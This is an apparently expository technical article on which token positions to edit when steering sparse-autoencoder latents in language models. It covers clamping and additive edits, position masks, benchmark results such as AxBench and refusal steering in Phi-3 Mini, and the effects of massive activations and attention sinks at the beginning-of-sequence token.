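# Choosing token positions for interventions on language model dictionary latents

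## Latents, edits and token positions

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few learned directions. The full set of directions forms a dictionary, and each entry is called a latent. Many latents match a recognisable subject. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers can change a latent's value while the model runs to test what the latent causes, or to push the model's output towards or away from the latent's subject.

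A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, and a latent has a separate value at each one, so anyone who edits a latent has to choose which tokens to edit it at. The edit can cover the whole text, only the user's prompt, only the model's reply, or a few tokens picked by some criterion. How the model moves information between tokens and what the edit adds to its activations help explain why these choices differ.

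### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

Tokens are words or pieces of words. Many models also place a special beginning-of-sequence token, the BOS token, before the text. The model turns each token into a vector, and a stack of layers then updates that vector by adding to it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, a 2025 paper on how models follow characters' beliefs in stories, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), writes the update at token t and layer ℓ as

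r_t^(ℓ+1) = r_t^(ℓ) + Attn_t^(ℓ) + MLP_t^(ℓ)

The running vector r is the residual stream. The MLP term comes from a multilayer perceptron, a block that works on each token separately. The attention term is different. In a standard transformer, as *Sightline* (2026) stresses, attention is the only operation that moves information from one position to another. (Some hybrid models replace part of their attention with state-space layers, which move information too.)

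An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector at each token. To update token t, it scores the query at t against the keys at t and all earlier tokens, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted sum of the values. A causal mask excludes later tokens, so information only flows forward. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model's vector at "bar" is the same in both sentences because the words that clarify its meaning come afterwards.

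Generation has two phases. In the prompt pass, the model processes the whole prompt at once. In decoding, it processes one new token per pass. The vector at the latest token gives probabilities for the next one, the system picks a token, and the cycle repeats. Since later tokens cannot alter earlier ones, the model stores the keys and values of every token it has processed and reuses them in each later pass. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) point out in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* that a system can compute this store once, for instance for a standard opening instruction, and reuse it across many requests.

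### The dictionary and its error term

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations at one place in the model, often the residual stream after a middle layer. Write h for the activation at one token. The encoder computes an activation value for each latent i:

z_i = ReLU(w_i · h + b_i)

Here w_i and b_i are learned weights, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. A latent fires at a token when its z there is above zero, and is silent otherwise. Some dictionaries use a different cut-off, such as a learned threshold for each latent or a rule that keeps only the k largest values. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that fire:

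ĥ = b_dec + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_F d_F

Each d_i is the decoder direction of one latent, F is the number of latents and b_dec is a constant vector. The rebuilt vector ĥ never matches the original h exactly, and the difference e = h − ĥ is the error term.

The reconstruction error can be large. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired at a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could be unexplained.

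### One formula for the edits

Clamping means setting a latent's activation to a chosen value c, whatever it was before. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into reconstruction and error, change one latent's value in the reconstruction, and leave the error alone. The algebra is short. Take one latent with activation z_t at token t and direction d. Replacing z_t by c changes the reconstruction to

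ĥ'_t = ĥ_t + (c − z_t) d

Adding the error term back gives ĥ_t + e_t + (c − z_t) d, and ĥ_t + e_t is just the original activation h_t. The constant vector and all the other latents drop out. With a position mask m_t, equal to 1 where the edit applies and 0 elsewhere, clamping is

h'_t = h_t + m_t (c − z_t) d

Additive steering skips the encoder. It adds a fixed multiple a of the decoder direction, the operation that *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents as interpretability researchers, uses for its steering experiments:

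h'_t = h_t + m_t a d

Ablation is clamping with c = 0, so its edit is −m_t z_t d. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses this form and also covers mean-ablation, which replaces z_t with a fixed reference value r and so adds (r − z_t) d. The clamp value c can also be negative, even though the encoder never outputs a negative number, and the result is then a negative multiple of d.

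The same additive formula applies to directions that don't come from a dictionary. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) add a vector that they trained directly on examples of the desired text. The formula's implications for token positions hold for any direction, but results measured with such vectors are only indirect evidence about latents.

The numbers c and a set the steering strength, and papers report them in different units. Templeton and colleagues measure clamp values in multiples of the latent's highest activation over the training data, and typically try values from −10 to 10. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024), a clamp of 10 means an activation of 10. Jørgensen and Hansen try values from 100 to 575. Readers can compare these figures only if they know how large the latent's ordinary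 activations are and how long d is.

The table below compares the edits on the prompt "Recommend a bridge to visit" and the model's reply, "The Golden Gate Bridge". There are ten tokens, counting the BOS token and one token per word. The activation values are invented, for a latent that fires on bridges. The last three columns give the multiple of d that each edit adds when it covers every position and the text stays fixed.

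| Position | Token | z_t | Clamp, c = 5 | Addition, a = 5 | Ablation, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BOS | 0 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| 2 | Recommend | 0 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| 3 | a | 0 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| 4 | bridge | 6 | −1 | +5 | −6 |
| 5 | to | 0 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| 6 | visit | 0 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| 7 | The | 0 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| 8 | Golden | 2 | +3 | +5 | −2 |
| 9 | Gate | 5 | 0 | +5 | −5 |
| 10 | Bridge | 8 | −3 | +5 | −8 |

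Addition moves every token by the same amount, while clamping moves each token by an amount that depends on how active the latent already is there. Clamping can therefore weaken a latent it was meant to strengthen. For example, a clamp of 5, meant to promote bridges, weakens the latent at the two tokens where it is most active. Where the latent is inactive, clamping at c and adding c are the same operation. Most latents are inactive at most tokens, so over a long text the two edits differ only at the few tokens where the text is already about the latent's subject.

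Ablating a latent sets its activation to zero, so it changes nothing at tokens where the latent is already inactive. Ablating it at every position therefore has the same effect as ablating it only where it fires. The choice between these two rules matters only for edits that add activation.

Clamping a latent to c sets its coefficient in the decoder's sum. Running the edited activation through the encoder again may not give c, because the encoder weights w and the decoder direction d are different vectors.

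### Dropping the error term

All of this assumes that researchers add the error term back. O'Brien and colleagues describe that step as optional, although they keep it in their main experiments on Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. Without it, a token that passes through the dictionary becomes

h'_t = h_t − e_t + m_t (c − z_t) d

The −e_t term has no mask, so it changes the activation at every token that passes through the dictionary, including tokens where the latent is inactive and tokens that the position rule excludes. An edit described as "only at position 4" therefore makes a small change at position 4 and also removes the error at every position. The fair comparison is with the model running on unedited reconstructions, because comparing with the original model mixes the effect of the latent with the effect of the missing error.

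How much harm it does to replace activations with their reconstructions depends on the dictionary and the token. O'Brien and colleagues found that the replacement hardly changed benchmark scores at the layer they steer, where their dictionary had unusually low loss. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that replacing the first token's activation made predictions significantly worse in layers where that activation is far larger than the rest, even though the dictionary reconstructs it well in relative terms. The formulas from here on keep the error term.

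### Position rules as masks

A position rule is a way of filling in m_t. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, use the same notation for learned changes to attention-head outputs, which do not come from a dictionary. For the ten tokens above, the main rules look like this:

| Rule | BOS | Recommend a bridge to visit | The Golden Gate Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every position | 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
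| Every position except BOS | 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Prompt only | 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Last prompt token only | 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Generated tokens only | 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Where the latent fires | 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 1 |
| Two selected generated tokens | 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists four of these as common in earlier steering work: all prompt tokens, the last prompt token, all output tokens, and all tokens. Bao and colleagues use a finer variant, editing the first p and last s tokens of the prompt. If the count starts at BOS, their setting of p = 2 and s = 2 would edit positions 1, 2, 5 and 6 here.

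The prompt and generation rules are easy to implement because they follow the two phases of generation. A prompt-only edit is on during the prompt pass and off during decoding, and a generation-only edit is the reverse. The firing rule requires running the encoder at every token, and its mask can't be written in advance because the activations in the reply depend on the tokens the model generates. The last row shows a budget of two edits. The budget sets the number of ones in the mask, and a separate criterion is needed to choose their positions.

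The model predicts each token from the position before it, so the four reply tokens come from positions 6, 7, 8 and 9. An edit applied only to generated tokens starts at position 7, so it cannot change the first reply token, "The". The edit at position 10 would affect the output only if the model generated an eleventh token. An edit at the last prompt token, position 6, directly affects the choice of "The", even though the mask counts that position as part of the prompt.

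### How an edit spreads

The mask records which tokens researchers edit, but an edit also affects later tokens. Suppose researchers edit the output of layer 10 only at position 4 ("bridge"). Layer 11 computes its key and value for position 4 from the edited vector. When its attention heads update positions 5 to 10, they compare queries with the changed key and mix in the changed value, so the vectors at those positions change too. Layer 12 and every layer after it then receive changed vectors at positions 4 to 10. The vectors at positions 1 to 3 don't change, because the causal mask prevents those positions from attending to position 4.

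With the text held fixed, layer 10 changes only at position 4, so z_t at that layer stays the same at every other token. The formulas can therefore treat z_t as given even when the mask covers many positions. An edit reaches other positions only through the attention layers after it, so an edit to the final layer's output affects only the prediction at its own position.

An edit applied only during the prompt pass still affects decoding, because it changes the cached keys and values in the layers above the edit, and every new token attends to them. Bao and colleagues say that their prompt-only vectors work mainly in this way, as an implicit edit of the cache. Conversely, if a system reuses keys and values that it computed earlier without the edit, an edit intended for every position misses the tokens they belong to.

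Edits can also affect later tokens through the generated text. An edit that changes the probabilities at one position may change which token the model outputs, which changes the context for everything after it. The latent's own activations then change as well, because the dictionary is processing different words.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, separated the two routes, using steering vectors built from contrasting prompts rather than dictionary latents. They fixed the text of a first exchange and added a concept vector to the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct while the model computed keys and values for that text. They then switched the vector off and asked, in a second turn, whether someone had injected a concept. When the prompt also included a document on how a model might access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" rose from about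 0.8% without injection to 39.9% with it. Because the text of the first exchange was the same in both cases, only the stored keys and values could have carried the difference. Random noise of the same size produced almost no shift.

Without the document, the probability barely moved, from 0.2% to 0.3%. An edit can therefore be present in the stored values but barely affect the output until a later question makes the model use it. Adding a latent's direction must be able to have the same kind of effect, because attention computes its keys and values from the whole residual vector, regardless of the source of the addition. This does not establish how strong the effect would be for a particular latent.

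When the mask covers many positions, these effects accumulate. If every position is edited, "Bridge" at position 10 is affected by its own edit and by the nine earlier ones. Belitsky and colleagues warn that this accumulation can turn small changes into oversteering.

### Reading, editing and measuring

Experiments on latents involve three sets of token positions: where researchers read the latent's activation, where they edit it, and where they measure the result. Papers do not always distinguish these sets. Jørgensen and Hansen use a different set for each step. They label a latent by how often it fires across the tokens of Stack Exchange posts, clamp it at every token including BOS, and have another language model grade the finished replies.

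A latent's activation at one token position does not reliably predict the effect of editing it at other positions. For example, ablating the bridge latent at every position can affect the first word of the reply, even though the latent is inactive at position 6, the last token of the prompt. The ablation removes 6d at position 4, and attention carries that change to position 6.

To measure how often this happens, Guo and colleagues fitted a linear predictor to each latent's score at the final position. They then compared the predicted effect of ablating the latent with a gradient-based estimate that covers every edited position. On GPT-2 and two Gemma 2 models, the predicted effect was practically zero for about a third of the selected pairs of latent and task, while the gradient-based estimate was not negligible. Almost none of the latents in those pairs ever fired at the final position.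 On Llama-3.1-8B the share was 4%, but there were only 23 pairs.

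## Editing a latent at every position

The simplest position mask has a 1 at every token, so the edit covers the BOS token, the rest of the prompt and the whole reply. This has become the default for steering with latents, partly for historical reasons and partly because it is easy to apply and has a strong effect.

### The Golden Gate demonstration

Templeton and colleagues used steering to check their labels. If a latent stands for a subject, raising it should make the model write about that subject. According to Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), raising the Golden Gate Bridge latent made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge. In May 2024, Anthropic let the public use a version of the model steered this way for a day. This version, called Golden Gate Claude, brought up the bridge in conversations on unrelated subjects.

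A demonstration like this needs an edit that works at tokens where the latent is inactive. Anthropic notes that the latent fires on discussions of the bridge in languages including English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. Templeton and colleagues found weaker activations on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. A request for a pasta recipe mentions none of these, so the latent's activation is zero and multiplying it by ten would have no effect. Clamping the latent at every token works on any prompt and doesn't require choosing tokens in advance.

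Jørgensen and Hansen clamp latents at every token, using a procedure they take from Templeton and colleagues. Their use of it doesn't show which tokens Anthropic edited for the public demonstration, or whether including the BOS token matters.

### A constant change to the network

Additive steering at every position is equivalent to changing one constant in the model. In many models, the MLP block of a layer ends by adding a bias b, a fixed vector that is the same for every token. Adding a multiple a of the direction d to the layer's output at every token has exactly the same result as replacing that bias by

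b' = b + a d

Engineers can add such a bias to a model that lacks one. The steered system is then an ordinary model with one altered parameter. It applies the edit to the prompt and reply alike and needs no encoder at runtime. Researchers can run any benchmark on it and compare it with a fine-tuned model, whose weight changes also act at every token. Editing only some positions lacks these advantages because something outside the network has to track where the edit applies.

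Clamping comes close to this, since it departs from a constant addition only where the latent fires.

The full mask also gives an edit its greatest reach through attention. A head in the next layer obtains each token's value vector by multiplying the activation by a matrix W_V, so adding a d at some tokens shifts their values by a W_V d. With the attention weights held fixed, the head's output at token t shifts by

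A_t a W_V d

where A_t is the share of its attention that the head at token t gives to edited tokens. Suppose that a head at the end of "Recommend a bridge to visit" gives a fifth of its attention to "bridge". Editing only "bridge" passes on a fifth of the full shift. Editing every token passes on all of it, because the weights sum to one.

How attention weights change also depends on the mask. A full mask shifts every key by the same amount, which changes all of a query's scores equally and so does not affect its attention weights. Under this mask, only the shift in the query can change the weights. A partial mask shifts only some keys, which can increase or decrease attention to the edited tokens. In a real model, normalisation layers and position encodings make these descriptions approximate.

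A steering strength that suits the full mask will often be too weak for a mask that covers only a few tokens, so comparing full and partial steering at equal strength partly compares the total amount of steering. If steering leaves the tokens themselves unchanged, the shift one head passes on does not keep growing with the length of the text, because A_t cannot exceed 1. The accumulation that Belitsky and colleagues warn about must therefore come from the shifts successive layers add and from the text the model has already generated.

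### Addition and clamping in AxBench

The Golden Gate demonstration showed that a strong edit to one well-chosen latent can work. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the method works on average. The benchmark covers two layers in each of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts are the published labels of latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for these models. For each concept, the steered model answers ten general instructions in up to 128 tokens. GPT-4o mini rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: whether it contains the concept, relates to the instruction and is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

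The main experiments add the latent's decoder direction. The strength is a multiple of the latent's highest recorded activation. Wu and colleagues try 14 multiples, choose the best for each concept on five of the instructions and report the score on the other five. They also test clamping and a variant that they call minimum clamping, which raises the latent to c where it is below c and otherwise leaves it alone:

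h'_t = h_t + (max(c, z_t) − z_t) d

The table gives their mean scores and, for comparison, the scores of two methods that don't use latents. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by training only small additions to its weight matrices.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
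| Latent, addition | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Latent, minimum clamping | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.123 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Latent, clamping | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.088 |

Clamping scores about half as much as addition, although the gap narrows in the larger model. This is surprising, because the two edits are equivalent wherever the latent is inactive. Clamping can weaken the latent where it is already active, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because 12 of the 14 clamp values that Wu and colleagues try are above the latent's highest recorded activation. At those values, ordinary clamping hardly ever lowers the latent, so it is nearly identical to minimum clamping, which never lowers the latent and scores no better. The similar scores of the two versions are therefore little evidence of how they differ at moderate strengths.

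The formula may account for some of the gap. As printed, it computes the latent's value as the product of the encoder weights and the activation, without the bias and threshold that normally set an inactive latent to zero. A clamp that follows this formula literally subtracts a different multiple of d at every token, including tokens where the latent is inactive, so it differs from addition everywhere. But the formula may only be shorthand for the full encoder, in which case the gap remains unexplained.

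Wu and colleagues do not state at which positions they edit latents. Their formulas apply to a generic token and contain no mask. For another of their methods, a steering vector trained on examples, they say that they edit each token's representation. AxBench therefore probably edits latents at every position too, though they do not specify whether this includes BOS. All three latent edits appear to use the same positions, so the differences between them come from the edit rather than the mask.

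### Better latents under the same rule

Jørgensen and Hansen clamp at every token and obtain much higher scores than those in AxBench. Their result is a reason to doubt that editing everywhere is too crude to work, as the low AxBench scores could suggest.

They choose and label latents differently. They take posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics, and measure how often each latent fires across a post's tokens. A latent matches a tag if frequent firing predicts that tag well. They then drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that score poorly on an estimate of steering ability, and keep the 50 best remaining latent-tag pairs. For each pair, they try 20 clamp values, from 100 to 575 in steps of 25, on 20 AxBench instructions. They choose the value by cross-validation, so they never score a value on the instructions they used to select it.

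On Gemma 2 9B, at layers 17 and 32, latents from several forums score about as well as AxBench's LoRA reference (around 0.6), but prompting does better. The researchers tuned their pipeline's parameters on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so the layer 17 results are from a held-out layer.

As a control, they sampled 100 latents at random and used the published labels, and the scores stayed close to those of Wu and colleagues. The published labels often describe what a latent fires on, which may not be what it makes the model write. Simpler labels also help, since prompting improves with the new labels too. But latents also catch up with prompting on the concept rating alone, which an easier label would not explain by itself.

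Jørgensen and Hansen say they also depart from AxBench by tuning the strength for each latent. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for every concept, so the tuning probably explains little of the gain. Jørgensen and Hansen did not manage to steer well when they applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a different collection of dictionaries.

With a latent for alcohol clamped at every position, the model correctly translates "good evening" into French and then warns the user to drink responsibly. This reply scores 1.5 out of 2. With a latent for China clamped, the model answers a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. This reply scores zero because it has nothing to do with the question, even though the concept is fully present. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" and consider it mainly useful in research,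 where it can confirm what a latent causes.

A public replication of the Golden Gate demonstration used an Eiffel Tower latent in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had a similar mix of success and damage. Its additive version changes the layer's output at every position. The best strength was about half the typical length of an activation vector at that layer, or roughly twice the latent's highest recorded activation. The useful range was narrow and depended on the prompt. In informal trials, a strength of 8 made the model describe itself as a large metal structure when asked "Who are you?", and 11 produced repetitive gibberish. When the user asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 brought in the tower. On an AxBench-style scale, the model with tuned steering scored 0.44, against 1.67 for an unedited model instructed to mention the tower.

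In that replication, clamping made the model mention the tower more often than addition did, without a loss of fluency. AxBench found the opposite order. The two experiments differ in model, dictionary and judge, and one of them covers a single concept, so we can't assume that either order holds in general.

### The cost in general ability

AxBench instructions are open-ended, so a reply can mention a bridge and still be useful. Tests with right and wrong answers show other kinds of harm from editing a latent. O'Brien and colleagues measured such harm in 2024, when they clamped a latent to make Phi-3 Mini refuse dangerous requests more often.

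To find the latent, they asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and recorded which latents fired during its refusal. They clamped each of 52 candidates to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts and chose the one that most increased refusals of unsafe requests. They then tested it on Wild Guard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, and on two tests of general ability, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

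| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt asking for caution | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Latent clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Latent clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

At a clamp of 12, the model refuses nearly all unsafe prompts, but it also refuses two thirds of the safe ones and loses more than half of its score in mathematics. Its MMLU score is not far above the 25% that guessing would give. O'Brien and colleagues found no test question that the steered model refused, so the lower scores come from wrong answers. On MMLU, the model chose option C far more often than the others. Reconstruction alone hardly changed the scores, so the dictionary's reconstruction error does not explain the drop. The damage is also not specific to refusal,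 since clamping a latent for Western philosophy could lower the scores even further.

The harm depends heavily on the strength of the edit. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, raising the clamp on one refusal latent from 2.5 to 3 increased refusals of unsafe prompts only from 80.0% to 82.2%, while the GSM8K score fell from 60.7% to 7.1%. Weak edits can do little harm. O'Brien and colleagues clamped two latents in Phi-3 Mini to 4 and tested the model on harmful requests followed by a string of tokens that an algorithm had optimised to defeat its refusals. The attack's success rate fell from 53.8% to 13.0%, while the model's MMLU score fell by three points and its GSM8K score rose slightly.

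O'Brien and colleagues do not say which positions they edit, and the clamping formula in their appendix has no token index. They describe the refusal latents as "consistently active" during steering, which suggests that they edit every token. If so, the refusal latent would be on throughout the worked examples in their prompts, eight for GSM8K and five for MMLU, before the model starts to answer.

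### Activating a latent where it never fires

The main objection to the full mask is that it puts the model in states that ordinary text does not produce. Dictionary training makes latents sparse. The dictionary in Phi-3 Mini allows 32 of its 24,576 latents to fire at each token, so the average latent fires at one token in 768. In the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, the average is less than one token in 100,000. About 65% of that dictionary's latents never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, but even without them the average is less than one token in about 39,000. Individual latents can fire much more or less often than average, but very few fire at every token of a conversation. Clamping a latent at several times its highest recorded activation makes its strength unusual as well as its frequency.

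This plausibly causes much of the damage in Phi-3 Mini. A mathematics problem gives no reason for a refusal latent to be active, so later layers have to process a strong signal that normally accompanies a different kind of text. Two further experiments by O'Brien and colleagues are relevant to this explanation.

In the first, they steered only when a classifier judged the prompt unsafe. This removed much of the loss in general ability, which confirms that the loss comes from steering prompts that don't need it. Refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts still rose by 27.6 percentage points, less than the 37.7 under constant steering because the classifier missed some unsafe prompts. But the classifier switches the edit on or off for a whole conversation, so the result cannot show whether the harm on a steered prompt comes from tokens where the latent is inactive, tokens where it fires, or both.

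The second experiment comes closer to comparing positions. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the latent's value by a fixed factor instead of clamping it, so that the edit would grow with its original value. A factor of 100 slightly increased refusals of safe prompts and did not affect general ability, but above a factor of 500 the MMLU score dropped sharply. Strong edits therefore still reduced general ability, even though multiplying leaves the latent at zero wherever it was inactive.

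Even this is an imperfect test of the objection, because the researchers multiplied the latent's value before the dictionary's cut-off, which keeps only the 32 largest latents at each token. A latent can have a small positive value at that stage and still not fire. Multiplying that value by several hundred may lift it into the top 32, so that the latent fires at tokens where it normally wouldn't.

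A test of position alone would change only the mask and keep the latent, layer and type of edit fixed. None of the experiments described here does this. The AxBench comparison changes the type of edit, Jørgensen and Hansen change the latents and their labels, and O'Brien and colleagues mainly change the strength and the prompts steered. Jørgensen and Hansen's scores show that steering can work fairly well when every token is edited, including BOS, but not whether a smaller mask would have worked as well with less damage. Testing that would also require tuning the strength separately for each mask, since a smaller mask passes on less of the edit through attention.

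## Beginning-of-sequence and attention-sink tokens

At most positions in a text, activation vectors have similar lengths, and an edit of a given size has a similar relative effect. A few tokens are exceptions. The first token, whether or not it is BOS, often has an activation many times longer than the others. Most of that length comes from a few extremely large values, called massive activations. Many attention heads also give such a token a large share of their attention regardless of the text, which makes it an attention sink. An edit applied at every position also changes these tokens, where it can have almost no effect or do serious damage, depending on the type of edit.

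### How massive activations form

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the process in Llama and Qwen models. It starts in attention, where the causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1. For this token, the attention block amounts to multiplication by the same matrix in every prompt. In trained models, this turns the token's vector towards a particular direction u.

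An early feed-forward block (another name for the MLP block) then amplifies the result. In these models, the block multiplies two linear functions of its input x, after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. For first tokens in Llama 2 7B, the nonlinear function changes almost nothing, so each output is roughly a quadratic function of x. In a few channels, meaning single entries of the activation vector, one direction dominates:

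output_k ≈ λ_k (u · x)²

The factor λ_k is extremely large in those channels. They all share nearly the same direction u, so a token that points along u gets extreme values in all of them, in fixed proportions. Tokens that point in other directions get values near zero there.

The residual stream then carries these values forward. Later layers typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same channels, until a few layers near the end add equal and opposite values. In Llama 2 7B, the second of 32 layers creates the massive activations and the 31st removes them. In Qwen2.5 7B, the fourth and fifth of 28 layers create them and the last two remove them. An edit in a middle layer therefore takes place while the massive activations are present.

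Almost any token produces massive activations in these models when it comes first. Sun and colleagues placed every vocabulary item at the first position in seven models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items produced massive activations there. The same items rarely did so at later positions. The main exceptions are delimiters such as full stops and newlines. In many early-layer heads, these tokens attend mostly to themselves, so they go through nearly the same fixed multiplication as a first token.

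### How normalisation turns them into sinks

Before each attention block, the model normalises every token's vector h. Leaving out a learned scale, the operation is

x = √D · h / ‖h‖

where D is the number of channels and ‖h‖ is the length, or norm, of h. Normalisation brings the massive values down to a moderate size. Since those values account for nearly all of the vector's length, it also shrinks every other channel to almost zero. What remains is a few channels in fixed proportions, so all tokens with massive activations end up with nearly the same normalised vector.

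Each attention head computes its keys from these normalised vectors, so such tokens also have nearly the same key in every text. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. That key therefore gets the highest score almost regardless of the text, and the token becomes a sink. Sun and colleagues describe the sink as a default place for attention that is not needed elsewhere. Researchers disagree about whether it does more than that. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, cites one analysis that treats the sink as an implicit no-op and another that found it encodes global information that shapes the output.

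Attention sinks do not require massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different forms of normalisation and measured how common sinks were in each. An extra normalisation at the end of each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but lowered the sink measure only from 46.0% to 44.7%. Replacing normalisation with a function that acts on each channel separately cut the largest activation to 153 and raised the sink measure to 61.0%.

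This matters because much of the work on steering with latents uses Gemma 2, which normalises at both the start and the end of each attention and MLP block (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024, *Gemma Scope*). Its massive activations may therefore be smaller than Llama's or Qwen's, and results on Gemma 2 may not carry over to those models.

### Which tokens carry massive activations

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much massive activations dominate a layer and which tokens are responsible. They computed the first principal component of a middle layer's activations (the "top component" below), which is the direction along which the activations vary most. If a few tokens have huge values along one direction, that direction accounts for nearly all of the variance, and its share should drop sharply when those tokens are left out.

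The table gives the top component's share of the variance for texts of up to 128 tokens. The third column leaves out the first entry of each row of the input array, and the fourth also leaves out special tokens such as BOS.

| Model | All tokens | Without first entry | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
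| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

In GPT-2, and in Llama with BOS, the first token is responsible for almost all of the effect. In Qwen and Pythia, later tokens also have massive activations, and leaving out special tokens does not remove them. Removing BOS from Llama's input slightly raises the top component's share, and some of the massive activations then occur at later positions. Gemma, by contrast, has no dominant component without BOS.

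In the Gemma row with BOS, leaving out the first entry barely lowers the share, but leaving out special tokens removes most of it. Left padding would explain this. When a program processes texts of different lengths together, it adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. If the padding goes on the left, the first entry of a shorter text is padding and BOS comes later.

The token counts in Delisle and Tan's results let us check this explanation. Adding BOS to 128 Gemma texts raises the number of tokens by only 78. The other 50 texts must already have filled all 128 positions, so adding BOS pushed out their last token. With left padding, leaving out the first position would therefore remove those 50 texts' BOS tokens and leave 78. If BOS tokens make up a fraction p of all tokens and share the same massive activation, the variance they cause is proportional to p(1 − p). Going from 128 BOS tokens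 to 78 multiplies this variance by 0.615. The ratio of top-component variance to all other variance then falls from 3.26 to 2.01, so the top component's share of total variance is 66.7%, the reported figure.

The results for texts of up to 512 tokens are also consistent with left padding. Adding BOS raises the count by 128, so no text fills its row, and the share stays at 70.8% when the first entry is excluded. Left padding is a well-supported inference, but Delisle and Tan don't specify the padding for this test, and they describe right padding for the texts they used to train dictionaries. If the inference is correct, Gemma's massive activations are on BOS, as Llama's are.

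### Deleting the top component

The massive activation at the first position contains no information about the text after it, but later tokens still depend on that activation. Delisle and Tan tested this by replacing the activation's coefficient along the top component at every token. They replaced it either with its average over all tokens, which they call deletion, or with its average at the same position in other texts. The table gives the model's prediction loss in nats, where lower is better.

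| Model | Unedited | Component deleted | Average for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.76 | 3.09 | 2.76 |

Deletion raises Llama's loss by 2.01 nats, so the typical probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 7. Removing a random direction instead raises the loss by less than 0.02 nats in every model.

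The last column shows that the loss depends more on the massive activation being present than on its exact value. In Llama, BOS has the same vector in every text, so the average for its position equals the original and the loss does not change. In Qwen, the average removes only part of the loss increase, probably because later massive activations occur at different positions in different texts.

These edits act on a principal component, not on a latent, but we can infer from them that editing a latent at a sink is dangerous to the extent that it removes or outweighs this component, and that the danger is much greater in Llama and Qwen than in Gemma 2.

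### Dictionaries trained without these tokens

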